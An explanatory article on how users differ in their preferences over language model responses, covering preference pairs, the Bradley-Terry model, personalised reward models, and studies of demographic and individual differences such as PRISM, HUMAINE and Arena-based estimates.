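# How users differ in their preferences over language model responses, and how well those preferences can be predicted

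## What does it mean to say that users prefer different responses?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. For most prompts it could write many acceptable responses, and readers disagree about which is best. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask how baking soda differs from baking powder, and each is shown the same two responses. One explains in two sentences that baking soda needs an acid in the recipe to make dough rise, while baking powder already contains one. The other fills a page and includes a table of ingredients, typical uses, shelf life and substitutions. Both responses are correct, but Ana picks the short one and Ben picks the one with the table.

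Ana may have chosen the short answer because she likes short answers in general, because she was busy baking and would want the table on another day, or because she clicked without reading much of either response. Preference heterogeneity means only lasting differences between users in how much they value the same response, so a passing need or a careless click does not count. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the example of a user who usually likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. We can infer the usual preference from that user's past choices and the exception from the wording of the prompt.

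### How people record their choices

Most of the evidence comes as preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website for comparing language models, collects them in large numbers. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two models the site has picked, and then votes for one response, calls a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations don't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the site's founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explains that the site asks for comparisons rather than scores because it would be hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard.

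Some developers ask for a graded comparison, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, which rules out ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early eight-step scale whose developers still kept only the winner of each pair for training.

The main alternative to comparing responses in pairs is to rate each one. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Ratings hold more information than pairwise choices because they show how strongly someone felt, and a researcher can derive a ranking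 from ratings but not the reverse. However, rating takes more mental effort, and one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

Neither format records which response is correct. The chosen response is only better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that both may be right or both wrong. *Search Arena* (2025), which applies the same voting scheme to models that search the web, treats a vote as a sign of which response fits the voter's preferences. Voters on that site write the prompts themselves, so they know exactly what they wanted, while a hired annotator judging responses to someone else's prompt has to guess.

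### Utility and the Bradley-Terry model

To compare thousands of such choices, researchers use utility, a number that represents how much a given user values a given response. They can't observe utility directly, so they infer it from what people choose.

People do not always choose the same way twice, so the theory has to link utility to a probability. Fradkin and colleagues follow a standard approach from economics and split utility in two. A systematic part depends on the response, the prompt and the user. A random part, the shock, varies from one occasion to the next. The user picks whichever response has the higher total at that moment. Under a particular assumption about how the shocks vary (economists call it the type-I extreme value distribution), the chance of choosing A over B works out to

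P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

where uA and uB are the systematic utilities of the two responses. This rule is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who presented it in 1952.

If uA is 2 and uB is 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, the user picks A about 73% of the time. These utilities are measured in logits. Equal utilities give 50%, a lead of half a logit gives 62%, a lead of 2 logits gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 2.7. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. One logit corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

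Only differences between utilities affect choices. If Ana's utilities for responses A and B are 2 and 1, and Ben's are 12 and 11, they will choose A equally often, and we can't tell from their votes that Ben is happier with both responses. The size of the difference is also hard to infer from votes, because someone who clicks carelessly votes much like someone who hardly cares which response they get.

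The formula doesn't cover ties or users who reject both responses. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side and treat "both are bad" as a third option with its own utility. Other researchers may drop such votes, which leaves them with the clearer cases.

### From choices to a trained model

Developers collect these choices mainly to train models on them, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues developed an influential version of it before chatbots were common. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. Their software fitted a scoring function to the answers and trained the robot or game player to score highly on that function. This approach is useful because a person can recognise a good backflip, or a helpful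 answer, without being able to write down a formula for one.

Lambert describes the language-model version in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score representing its utility. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine this with other training, such as practice on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Human preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

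The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. For each preference pair, training imposes a penalty of −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the chosen response scores 1 logit above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 1 logit below, the penalty is 1.31. Training minimizes the total penalty over many thousands of pairs, which yields the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that this calculation is a binary logit model, the name by which economists already knew it.

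### When utility depends on the user

So far we have assumed that each response has the same utility for everyone. A reward model that makes this assumption is a pooled reward model, which developers fit to everyone's choices together. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe this as similar to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average.

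Letting users differ takes only a small change. Each utility gets a label i for the user:

P_i(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_iA − u_iB)))

Let A be the long response with the table and B the short one. Suppose A trails B by 1 logit for Ana, so she picks A 27% of the time, and leads by 2 logits for Ben, so he picks it 88% of the time. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of votes from each would predict that A wins about 57% of the time, a lead of 0.3 logits, which matches their combined votes but not the preferences of either one.

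Fradkin and colleagues build utility out of features of the response, such as its length, its accuracy and whether it has a table, and give each user their own weight on each feature. This makes it possible to predict preferences over new responses, which a separate utility for every user and response would not. Ana's weights might be −0.4 for the extra length and −0.6 for the table, which add up to her −1. Ben's might be 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose a new response is equally long but has no table. Compared with the short response, its utility is 0.5 logits higher for Ben and 0.4 lower for Ana, so Ben should pick it 62% of the time and Ana 40%.

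A personalised reward model gives a score that also depends on the user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes the pooled score as r(x, y) and the personalised score as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. The most direct way to build a personalised model is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. This would be ideal with unlimited data, but most users supply very little, so the usual alternative is a shared model that takes information about the user as an extra input.

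### Groups, types and individuals

What that information consists of depends on the level at which people differ, and researchers work at three.

A user group is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as age, country or political affiliation. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which included their gender, education, religion and country of birth, so that others could compare groups. Group membership is useful in practice because it can be available to a system before the person has made any choices. But a group's average doesn't show how much its members disagree among themselves.

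A user type is a set of people with similar preferences, and researchers infer it from choices without looking at any recorded attribute. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the choices come from K hidden subpopulations, each with its own utilities. The researcher sets the number K. The chance that A wins is then a weighted average of the chances within the subpopulations:

P(A over B) = w1 × P1(A over B) + … + wK × PK(A over B)

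The weights add up to 1, and in *MiCRo* they can change with the prompt. The choices aren't labeled by subpopulation, so the model has to estimate the memberships and the utilities together. The resulting subpopulations need not follow age, occupation or family.

The most detailed and accurate description gives each person their own utilities, as with Ana and Ben above. It is also the hardest to estimate, because a single user rarely provides enough choices. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this shortage as the reason to use data from similar people. The survey also notes that people may agree because they share a purpose. For example, users of a therapy chatbot may all want it to respond in the same manner, even if their preferences differ elsewhere.

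A person's preference can be written as the sum of the population average, their group's difference from that average, and their own difference from the group. Suppose the table leads by 0.5 logits in the whole population, that its lead is 0.2 smaller among people of Ana's age, and that it is another 1.3 smaller for Ana herself. Her preference is then 0.5 − 0.2 − 1.3 = −1. Someone who knew only her age would estimate a lead of 0.3 for the table and expect her to choose it. Her age moves the estimate in the right direction, but not far enough to change the prediction.

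### How much people differ, and how well anyone can predict it

Logits measure the size of the differences, which depends on the users. How well a user's choice can be predicted also depends on the prediction method and the information available to it. The usual measure of this is predictive accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs not used in training) for which a model correctly predicts the response the user chose. Random guessing gives 50%.

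The pooled model gives the table a small lead, so it predicts that both Ana and Ben will choose the table. It is right 88% of the time for Ben and 27% of the time for Ana, for an average of 57%. A personalised model with exactly the right utilities predicts the short response for Ana and the table for Ben. It is right 73% of the time for Ana and 88% for Ben, for an average of 81%. It still misses nearly one choice in five because each person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. A personalised model's score of 60% should therefore be compared with the pooled model's score on the same pairs, as well as with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

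Those two scores can be equal even when users differ a lot. If the table instead led by 0.5 logits for Ana and by 3 for Ben, they would still be 2.5 logits apart, not much less than before, but both would usually pick the table. Both models would then predict the table every time and score 79%. Barreto and colleagues describe the general case as a game in which a player picks one of two responses for a user drawn at random. Learning who the user is before picking never lowers the player's expected score, and on a given pair it raises the score only if users differ in which response they usually prefer.

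Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model's predictions are. If Ben picks the table, a model that gave it a 51% chance gets the same credit as one that gave it 99%. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration, meaning whether, for example, responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time.

Finally, researchers may test a model on held-out choices by seen users, whose earlier choices helped to train the shared part of the model, or by unseen users, who contributed nothing to it. Barreto and colleagues treat these as separate problems and work on the harder one, predicting for unseen users. A company faces that problem whenever someone new signs up.

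## How differently do demographic and national groups rate responses?

Knowing a new user's country or age is useful only if groups rate the same responses differently, and these differences are hard to measure. The largest studies let people write their own prompts. If older people ask more about health, a model that handles health well will rank higher among them, even if people of every age would judge its answers the same way. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone responses from one shared pool, but people then judge answers to questions they never asked.

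### How model rankings move between groups

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues collected ratings in November and December 2023 from 1,500 participants, who wrote their own prompts. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to the person's values, and two about something people disagree on where they live. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21 and told to stay within 50 words, answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ratings are now useful mainly for showing how the raters differ.

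Kirk and colleagues used a random walk to turn ratings into a ranking of models. The walk starts with any model as the provisional favourite, then repeatedly draws a challenger at random and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins over the favourite. A model's score is the share of time it spends as favourite in the long run.

The ranking of 21 models differed by participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

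However, these are the most striking of many changes in rank, and the ranking is noisy. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. A sample of 100 people provides only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models. The data also cover few countries in most regions, so the result for Asia describes English-speaking online workers from a handful of places.

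*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a larger study that gives more stable estimates for the US and the UK. It compared 28 models using 23,404 participants from the two countries, with a method called HUMAINE. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants for both this study and PRISM. Prolific therefore has an interest in the conclusion that developers need demographically varied samples, though the data are public and others can check them.

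Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style and trust.

Petrova and colleagues analysed these votes with a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model adds ties as a third outcome. The hierarchical part gives each chatbot a shared score plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnicity and political affiliation. For a given participant, the advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B is

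η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

where θ is the shared score and u is the sum of the three adjustments that apply to that participant. The division by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the scale of a single one. The outcomes then have these probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Here ν sets how common ties are, and Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν makes the three probabilities add up to 1. If ν is 0.25 and η is 0.5, A wins 66% of the time, B wins 24%, and 10% are ties. Without the ties, A wins 73% of the remaining comparisons, so half a unit of η corresponds to 1 logit.

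Each adjustment is a random draw multiplied by a scale, τ, which the researchers estimate separately for age, ethnicity and politics. They assume in advance that τ is small, about 0.08 on average, so adjustments start close to zero and move far from it only when many votes show a consistent pattern. If 20 people over 55 happen to favour one chatbot, the estimate for their age band barely moves, but if 2,000 do, it moves most of the way to the value calculated from their votes alone. This effect, called shrinkage, is useful here because 28 chatbots and so many groups require hundreds of adjustments, some of which would otherwise look large by luck.

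Age made the most difference. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, came first among the older groups in both countries.

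It is hard to tell whether 2.8 places is a large difference. Ranks exaggerate differences where scores are close, and Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked chatbots. If ten chatbots are within 0.1 logits of one another, a gain of 0.1 logits can move the lowest of them to the top of the ten, while raising its chance of winning a vote from 50% to only 52.5%. Petrova and colleagues report the group differences in places rather than logits, and they don't report how much ranks would differ between groups formed at random. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain the result on age, though, because there are only three age bands. Each has more people in it than most of the ethnic or political groups, so its ranking should be less noisy.

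Older people also declared more ties. When voting on the chatbots overall, people aged 55 and over declared a tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. That is about one extra tie in every 36 votes, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. The gap was wider on task performance, where ties rose from 32% to 39%. On communication style, every age group declared ties 17 to 20% of the time. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all votes were ties, probably because ordinary chats seldom test those qualities. Groups could therefore disagree sharply about trust without data like these showing it.

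The analysis also assumes that adjustments add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. The assumption held up well for age and politics in the US, where combinations of the two explained only 7% of the variation. In the UK the figure was 35%, and tie rates for some combinations of politics and ethnicity differed from the predicted sum by up to 8.5 points. But some of the British groups are tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who cast only 26 votes in the data.

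### Different tastes or different questions?

Demographic groups raise different topics with language models. Kirk and colleagues sorted the PRISM prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the links they tested were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

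The topic in turn affects which model people prefer. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and badly when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Ranking models only on data from people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation reduced this problem but didn't remove it, since two people can both pick controversial subjects but different ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on choosing a model, described below, can't separate differences in preferences from differences in prompts.

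Still, people from different groups often wrote similar prompts. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the people asking were at least as varied as a random draw would make them. One cluster, on whether God exists, had prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Occasionally, several people received the same response. Eight people who typed "hello" got an identical greeting, and their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. When one person rated the same response twice, the two scores typically differed by a single point, so the slider's imprecision can't explain a spread that wide. These cases show that individuals disagree, or at least use the scale differently, when rating the same response to the same prompt, but there are far too few of them to compare groups.

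HUMAINE has the same limitation. Sending each message to both chatbots makes the comparison fair for the person who wrote it, but a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may have brought different topics. The conversations covered 41 topics, with health the most common at 13%. Petrova and colleagues labelled every conversation by topic, but their ranking model has no term for it, so the age effect could be partly an effect of topic. This matters for anyone who wants to conclude that older people have different preferences, but not for a developer who only wants to know which chatbot older customers will like, because those customers will bring their own topics anyway.

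### When groups judge the same responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany, five prompts each, drawn at random from a shared pool of 1,761 and each paired with one response. Participants rated every response they saw for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. German participants read translations. Because the prompts were assigned at random, no group systematically got worse responses than another.

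Even a fair comparison can miss differences between groups if the responses they rate are too similar, and language models tend to write alike. Ali and colleagues note that the Community Alignment survey of 15,000 people in five countries found much less variety in models' answers than in people's preferences. To get more varied responses, Ali and colleagues used a model without safety training and, for some responses, instructed it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, so the results may not apply to requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

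Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios, which make the differences sound larger than they are. The 18% means that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating rather than a lower one were 0.82 times a woman's. If half of women would agree that a response is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 45% of men would. The table applies the same conversion to every significant difference they found.

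| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first group who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
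| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The gaps are therefore between 5 and 13 percentage points where opinion is evenly split, and smaller where most people agree. They are unlikely to be due to chance, because Ali and colleagues tested 70 differences, of which fewer than one should reach the 1% significance level by chance, and all seven in the table do. Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but not for helpfulness or toxicity, which suggests that the gaps don't come from a general habit of ticking "agree".

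Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between Americans' and Germans' ratings on any of the five qualities. The largest estimated gap, on helpfulness, was about 4 points using the table's conversion. This result does little to settle how much nationality matters, because both countries are rich and Western and the prompts came from English-language test sets.

Members of the same group often disagreed, too. Agreement on toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, political and ethnic group compared, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Most of these ratings also aren't preferences, since two people can agree that a response is insensitive and still differ over whether they would choose it. Helpfulness ratings probably come closest to preferences, and only the group aged 51 to 60 stood out in those.

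*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reanalysed participants' choices in over 1,300 comparisons of advice written by nine language models. The advice addressed a fixed set of personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money from someone who is short of it, rather than participants' own problems. The rank of Qwen1.5-110B, a large Chinese model, differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, out of a possible eight.

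The difference would be huge if it were real, but only 26 participants were American, compared with 181 who were British. If the Americans made a proportional share of the comparisons, they made about 160, or about 20 for each model against Wang and colleagues' reference model. A win rate based on 20 votes can easily be off by 10 points, and a much larger error wouldn't be surprising.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the gap is also doubtful. They suggest that empathy is involved and describe the British participants as more empathetic, but in their own questionnaire Americans scored higher on sharing other people's feelings, averaging 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.94 for Britons. The evidence on how preferences differ with empathy is somewhat better, since they split all the participants at the median score into two groups of reasonable size. Llama 3 70B ranked in the top two among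 people with high empathy but only fifth overall, while Qwen1.5-110B came first or second among people with low empathy.

### When one group's ratings decide for everyone

Developers usually collect ratings from a sample of people and then release one model to everybody. Kirk and colleagues simulated a simple version of this with the representative US sample in PRISM. They drew many small panels and, for each one, chose the model its members rated highest on average. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each type of panel, they recorded the chosen models' average rating among the whole sample, and then among women and non-binary people, non-White people and people under 45.

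Small panels more often picked a model that people liked less. Panels of men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. When a panel was restricted to one group, people outside that group tended to rate the chosen model lower. White panels' choices appeared to suit the sample as a whole slightly better than those of mixed panels but left non-White participants worse off, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

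Kirk and colleagues compare the panels by stochastic dominance. One type of panel dominates another if, for every rating, it is at least as likely to pick a model that scores above that rating. This method ranks the panels but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so one panel can dominate another by a trivial margin. The British sample gave similar results. In both countries the samples are small once divided into groups, and the losses might again come from different prompts as much as from different tastes.

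In the same experiment, no model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular model in the US had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected if raters had no preference. That chance could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone.

The 45% doesn't prove that users' preferences differ, though they may. Suppose everyone had identical preferences and the top model led each of its three rivals by 0.9 logits. If the Bradley-Terry rule is extended to a choice among four, the top model would win 45% of the time (e^0.9 is about 2.46, and 2.46 divided by 5.46 is 0.45). The other 55% of choices would come from variation between occasions. Showing that users differ requires evidence that particular people or groups keep choosing differently, which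 a single overall share can't provide.

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of seven small open models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the outputs from 0 to 1.

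The copies differed by small but statistically significant amounts. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between the men's and women's versions.

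The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Reducing each response's ratings to a majority vote lowered toxicity by only 0.158. Using only the responses on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039, though that also left much less data to train on. Averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. So the improvement may have come from the finer gradations in the ratings, and not specifically from including minority views.

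The group results are also hard to read as better or worse behaviour because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every copy. Two human experts agreed with 85% of the 50 scores they checked, but the experiment began from the finding that groups have different standards. Black participants, for example, saw more emotional awareness in the original responses than White participants did. They might also see more of it than GPT-4o-mini did in the copies trained on their own ratings. Ali and colleagues did not ask any group which copy it preferred.

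## How much do individuals differ, and over which features of a response?

Two people of the same age, gender and politics can still want opposite things from a chatbot, and most people cast too few votes for researchers to infer their individual preferences. Fradkin and colleagues therefore estimate how preferences are distributed across a population rather than what each person prefers. They used 128,317 Arena votes comparing 105 language models in English conversations from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Voters picked one of the two responses about 69% of the time, declared a tie 17% of the time and rejected both responses 15% of the time.

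### How the choice model works

Economists call this a random-coefficients model, because Fradkin and colleagues treat each user's weights on the features of a response (the coefficients) as a random draw from a distribution. In simplified form, the systematic utility of a response is

u = style + model − w × L(s)

The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The language model GLM 5.2 gave every response a factual accuracy score s from 0 to 10, and L(s) is the utility a response loses by scoring s instead of 10. The researchers estimated each of the ten steps separately, so a drop from 4 to 3 can lower utility more than a drop from 10 to 9. The weight w is 1 for the average user, 2 for someone who cares twice as much about accuracy, and 0 for someone who ignores it.

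The style term is a weighted sum of thirteen features, including length, lists, bold text, tables, emoji, links, tone and hedging. The model term includes a constant for each language model, which captures how much people like its responses for reasons other than the measured features. It also allows users' preferences to differ on three attributes of the model: its benchmark scores, how much text it can take in at once, and whether it reasons at length before answering.

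The prompt can change these weights. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three numbers that reflect the kind of response that tends to win on similar prompts. One is high when the winners tend to be long and heavily formatted. When it rises by one standard deviation, the penalty for inaccuracy falls to 0.58 times its usual size.

With u0 as the utility of rejecting both responses, the chance of picking A is

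P(A) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB) + exp(u0))

Among users who do pick a response, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Each voter's weights are unknown, so the researchers averaged this probability over the distribution of tastes, then looked for the distribution that makes the recorded votes most likely.

A split in tastes can be detected even when every vote is treated as coming from a new person. Suppose a table raises a response's score by 2 logits for half of users and lowers it by 2 for the other half, so the average effect is zero. Response A is more accurate than B, which is worth 1 logit. If neither has a table, A wins 73% of the time. If only A has one, it wins 95% of the time among people who like tables and 27% among those who don't, or 61% overall. The split therefore makes votes depend less on accuracy when only one response has a table.

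How often users reject both responses can also reveal a split in tastes. Suppose two responses without tables each have a utility of 1, and rejecting both has a utility of 0. Users then reject both 16% of the time. If both responses gain a table, people who like tables almost never reject both, but people who dislike them do so 58% of the time, and the overall rate rises to 30%. Without the split in tastes, the rate would have stayed at 16%.

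Fradkin and colleagues tested the method on votes simulated from known tastes. On average, it recovered standard deviations above 0.25 logits to within 5%, but it was unreliable for smaller ones. Their near-zero estimates for headers and for positive or negative tone are therefore little evidence of whether people differ on those features.

### Accuracy, tables, emoji and length

Accuracy has the largest effect on choices, mostly because people avoid bad answers. When two responses are otherwise alike, the average user picks one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but picks a perfect one over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Length has a larger effect than that last improvement in accuracy, since the average user picks a response one standard deviation longer (here, roughly three times as long) 60% of the time.

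Users differ widely in how much weight they give to accuracy. A user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight, which raises the 73% to about 83%. An estimated 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy.

That 16% depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Fradkin and colleagues started from a normal distribution and set all its negative values to zero, to rule out a preference for wrong answers. When they allowed negative weights, the model fitted the votes about as well, and 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate responses. When they instead divided users into three types, the fit improved, and 35% of users had a weight near zero, 48% had about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% had more than five times the average. It seems safe to say that some users care far more about accuracy than others, but not that 16% ignore it.

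Mistakes by the judge, GLM 5.2, could also make people look indifferent to accuracy, because someone may vote for a correct answer that it marked as wrong. A second language model moved more than half of the middling scores (4 to 6) into a higher or lower band. People who can't tell which answer is correct will also seem indifferent.

The researchers assumed that each style weight follows a normal distribution, so its mean and standard deviation determine the share of users on each side of zero. The weight on a table has a mean of 0.16 logits and a standard deviation of 0.78. Zero is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so 42% of users have a negative weight and prefer the response without a table. The same calculation gives 46% who dislike emoji and 9% who prefer shorter responses.

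The table below gives these estimates and adds shares for three more features, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The last two columns show how often a user would choose a response with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it.

| Feature | Mean weight (logits) | Standard deviation across users | Share of users who prefer less of it | Choice rate, user one standard deviation below the mean | Choice rate, user one standard deviation above |
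|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation more) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 52% | 67% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 35% | 72% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 29% | 75% |
| Bold text (one standard deviation more) | 0.06 | 0.26 | 41% | 45% | 58% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% | 17% | 81% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 63% | 40% | 55% |

Users disagree most about links, emoji and tables, but averaging their preferences hides almost all of this disagreement. The average preference about links, for example, is close to neutral, although hardly any users are indifferent to them. Most users prefer longer responses and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer them. Only 4% of responses contain a link and 6% a table, so strong disagreement about links and tables affects few votes.

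Studies of average tastes can't detect this kind of disagreement. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed arena, identifies bold text and varied vocabulary as the features most consistently associated with winning. This is compatible with the table's estimate that two in five users prefer less bold text.

Users also differ in the weight they place on whether a model reasons before answering. The standard deviation of that weight is 0.63 logits, nearly as large as for tables. After accounting for accuracy and style, the estimated spread for benchmark scores is close to zero, so there is no sign that some users value a higher-scoring model much more than others do.

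### Lasting tastes or passing ones?

Some of the spread in the table may come from individual users changing their preferences between visits. In the example with tables, the votes would look the same if every user liked tables on half of their visits and disliked them on the other half. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this. Arena links only some votes to the same visitor, mostly within one sitting, and their estimates don't use those links. They then simulate how much a platform could gain by choosing responses to suit each user, but those gains depend on users' tastes lasting.

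Researchers need several conversations from each person to distinguish lasting differences between people from variation between one person's conversations. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM ratings, where the typical participant had six conversations. For each of twelve features, they estimated how much its weight varied between people and between one person's conversations. After correcting for the number of tests, they found lasting differences between people for five features: length, refusals or disclaimers, coherence, density of facts, and lists or headings. For most features, however, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

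If the same were true on Arena, with half the variance between people and half within them, the standard deviations of lasting preferences would be about 0.7 times those in the table. This would make minority preferences rarer but barely change near-even splits. The share of users who prefer shorter responses would fall from 9% to about 3%, while the share who dislike tables would fall only from 42% to 39%.

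For length, though, the PRISM data themselves suggest that a minority of about 9% is realistic. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, in units of each person's own rating scale, and that lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people have a negative weight, meaning they prefer shorter responses. The close agreement with Arena is partly coincidence, because PRISM's models kept their answers to around 50 words, while Arena's average about 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

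Participants' written comments after their conversations also suggest that preferences about length last. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The statistical evidence for lasting differences isn't conclusive, because it comes mainly from one kind of statistical model. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out that the weight people give to length has no lasting variation. But the main result for length held up when Chen and colleagues accounted for some people habitually writing longer prompts, and simulations without lasting differences never produced evidence as strong as the real data did.

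### Does each user have their own ranking of models?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about individual differences. It ranks the models separately for each of the 115 most active users in an early Arena dataset, each with at least 25 votes, and then correlates each user's ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

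Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models using Elo ratings, which start every model at the same number and adjust it after each vote, and by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each user's votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, and 57% of users had a Bradley-Terry correlation below 0.1. They conclude that individual rankings "diverge dramatically" from the overall ranking, and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

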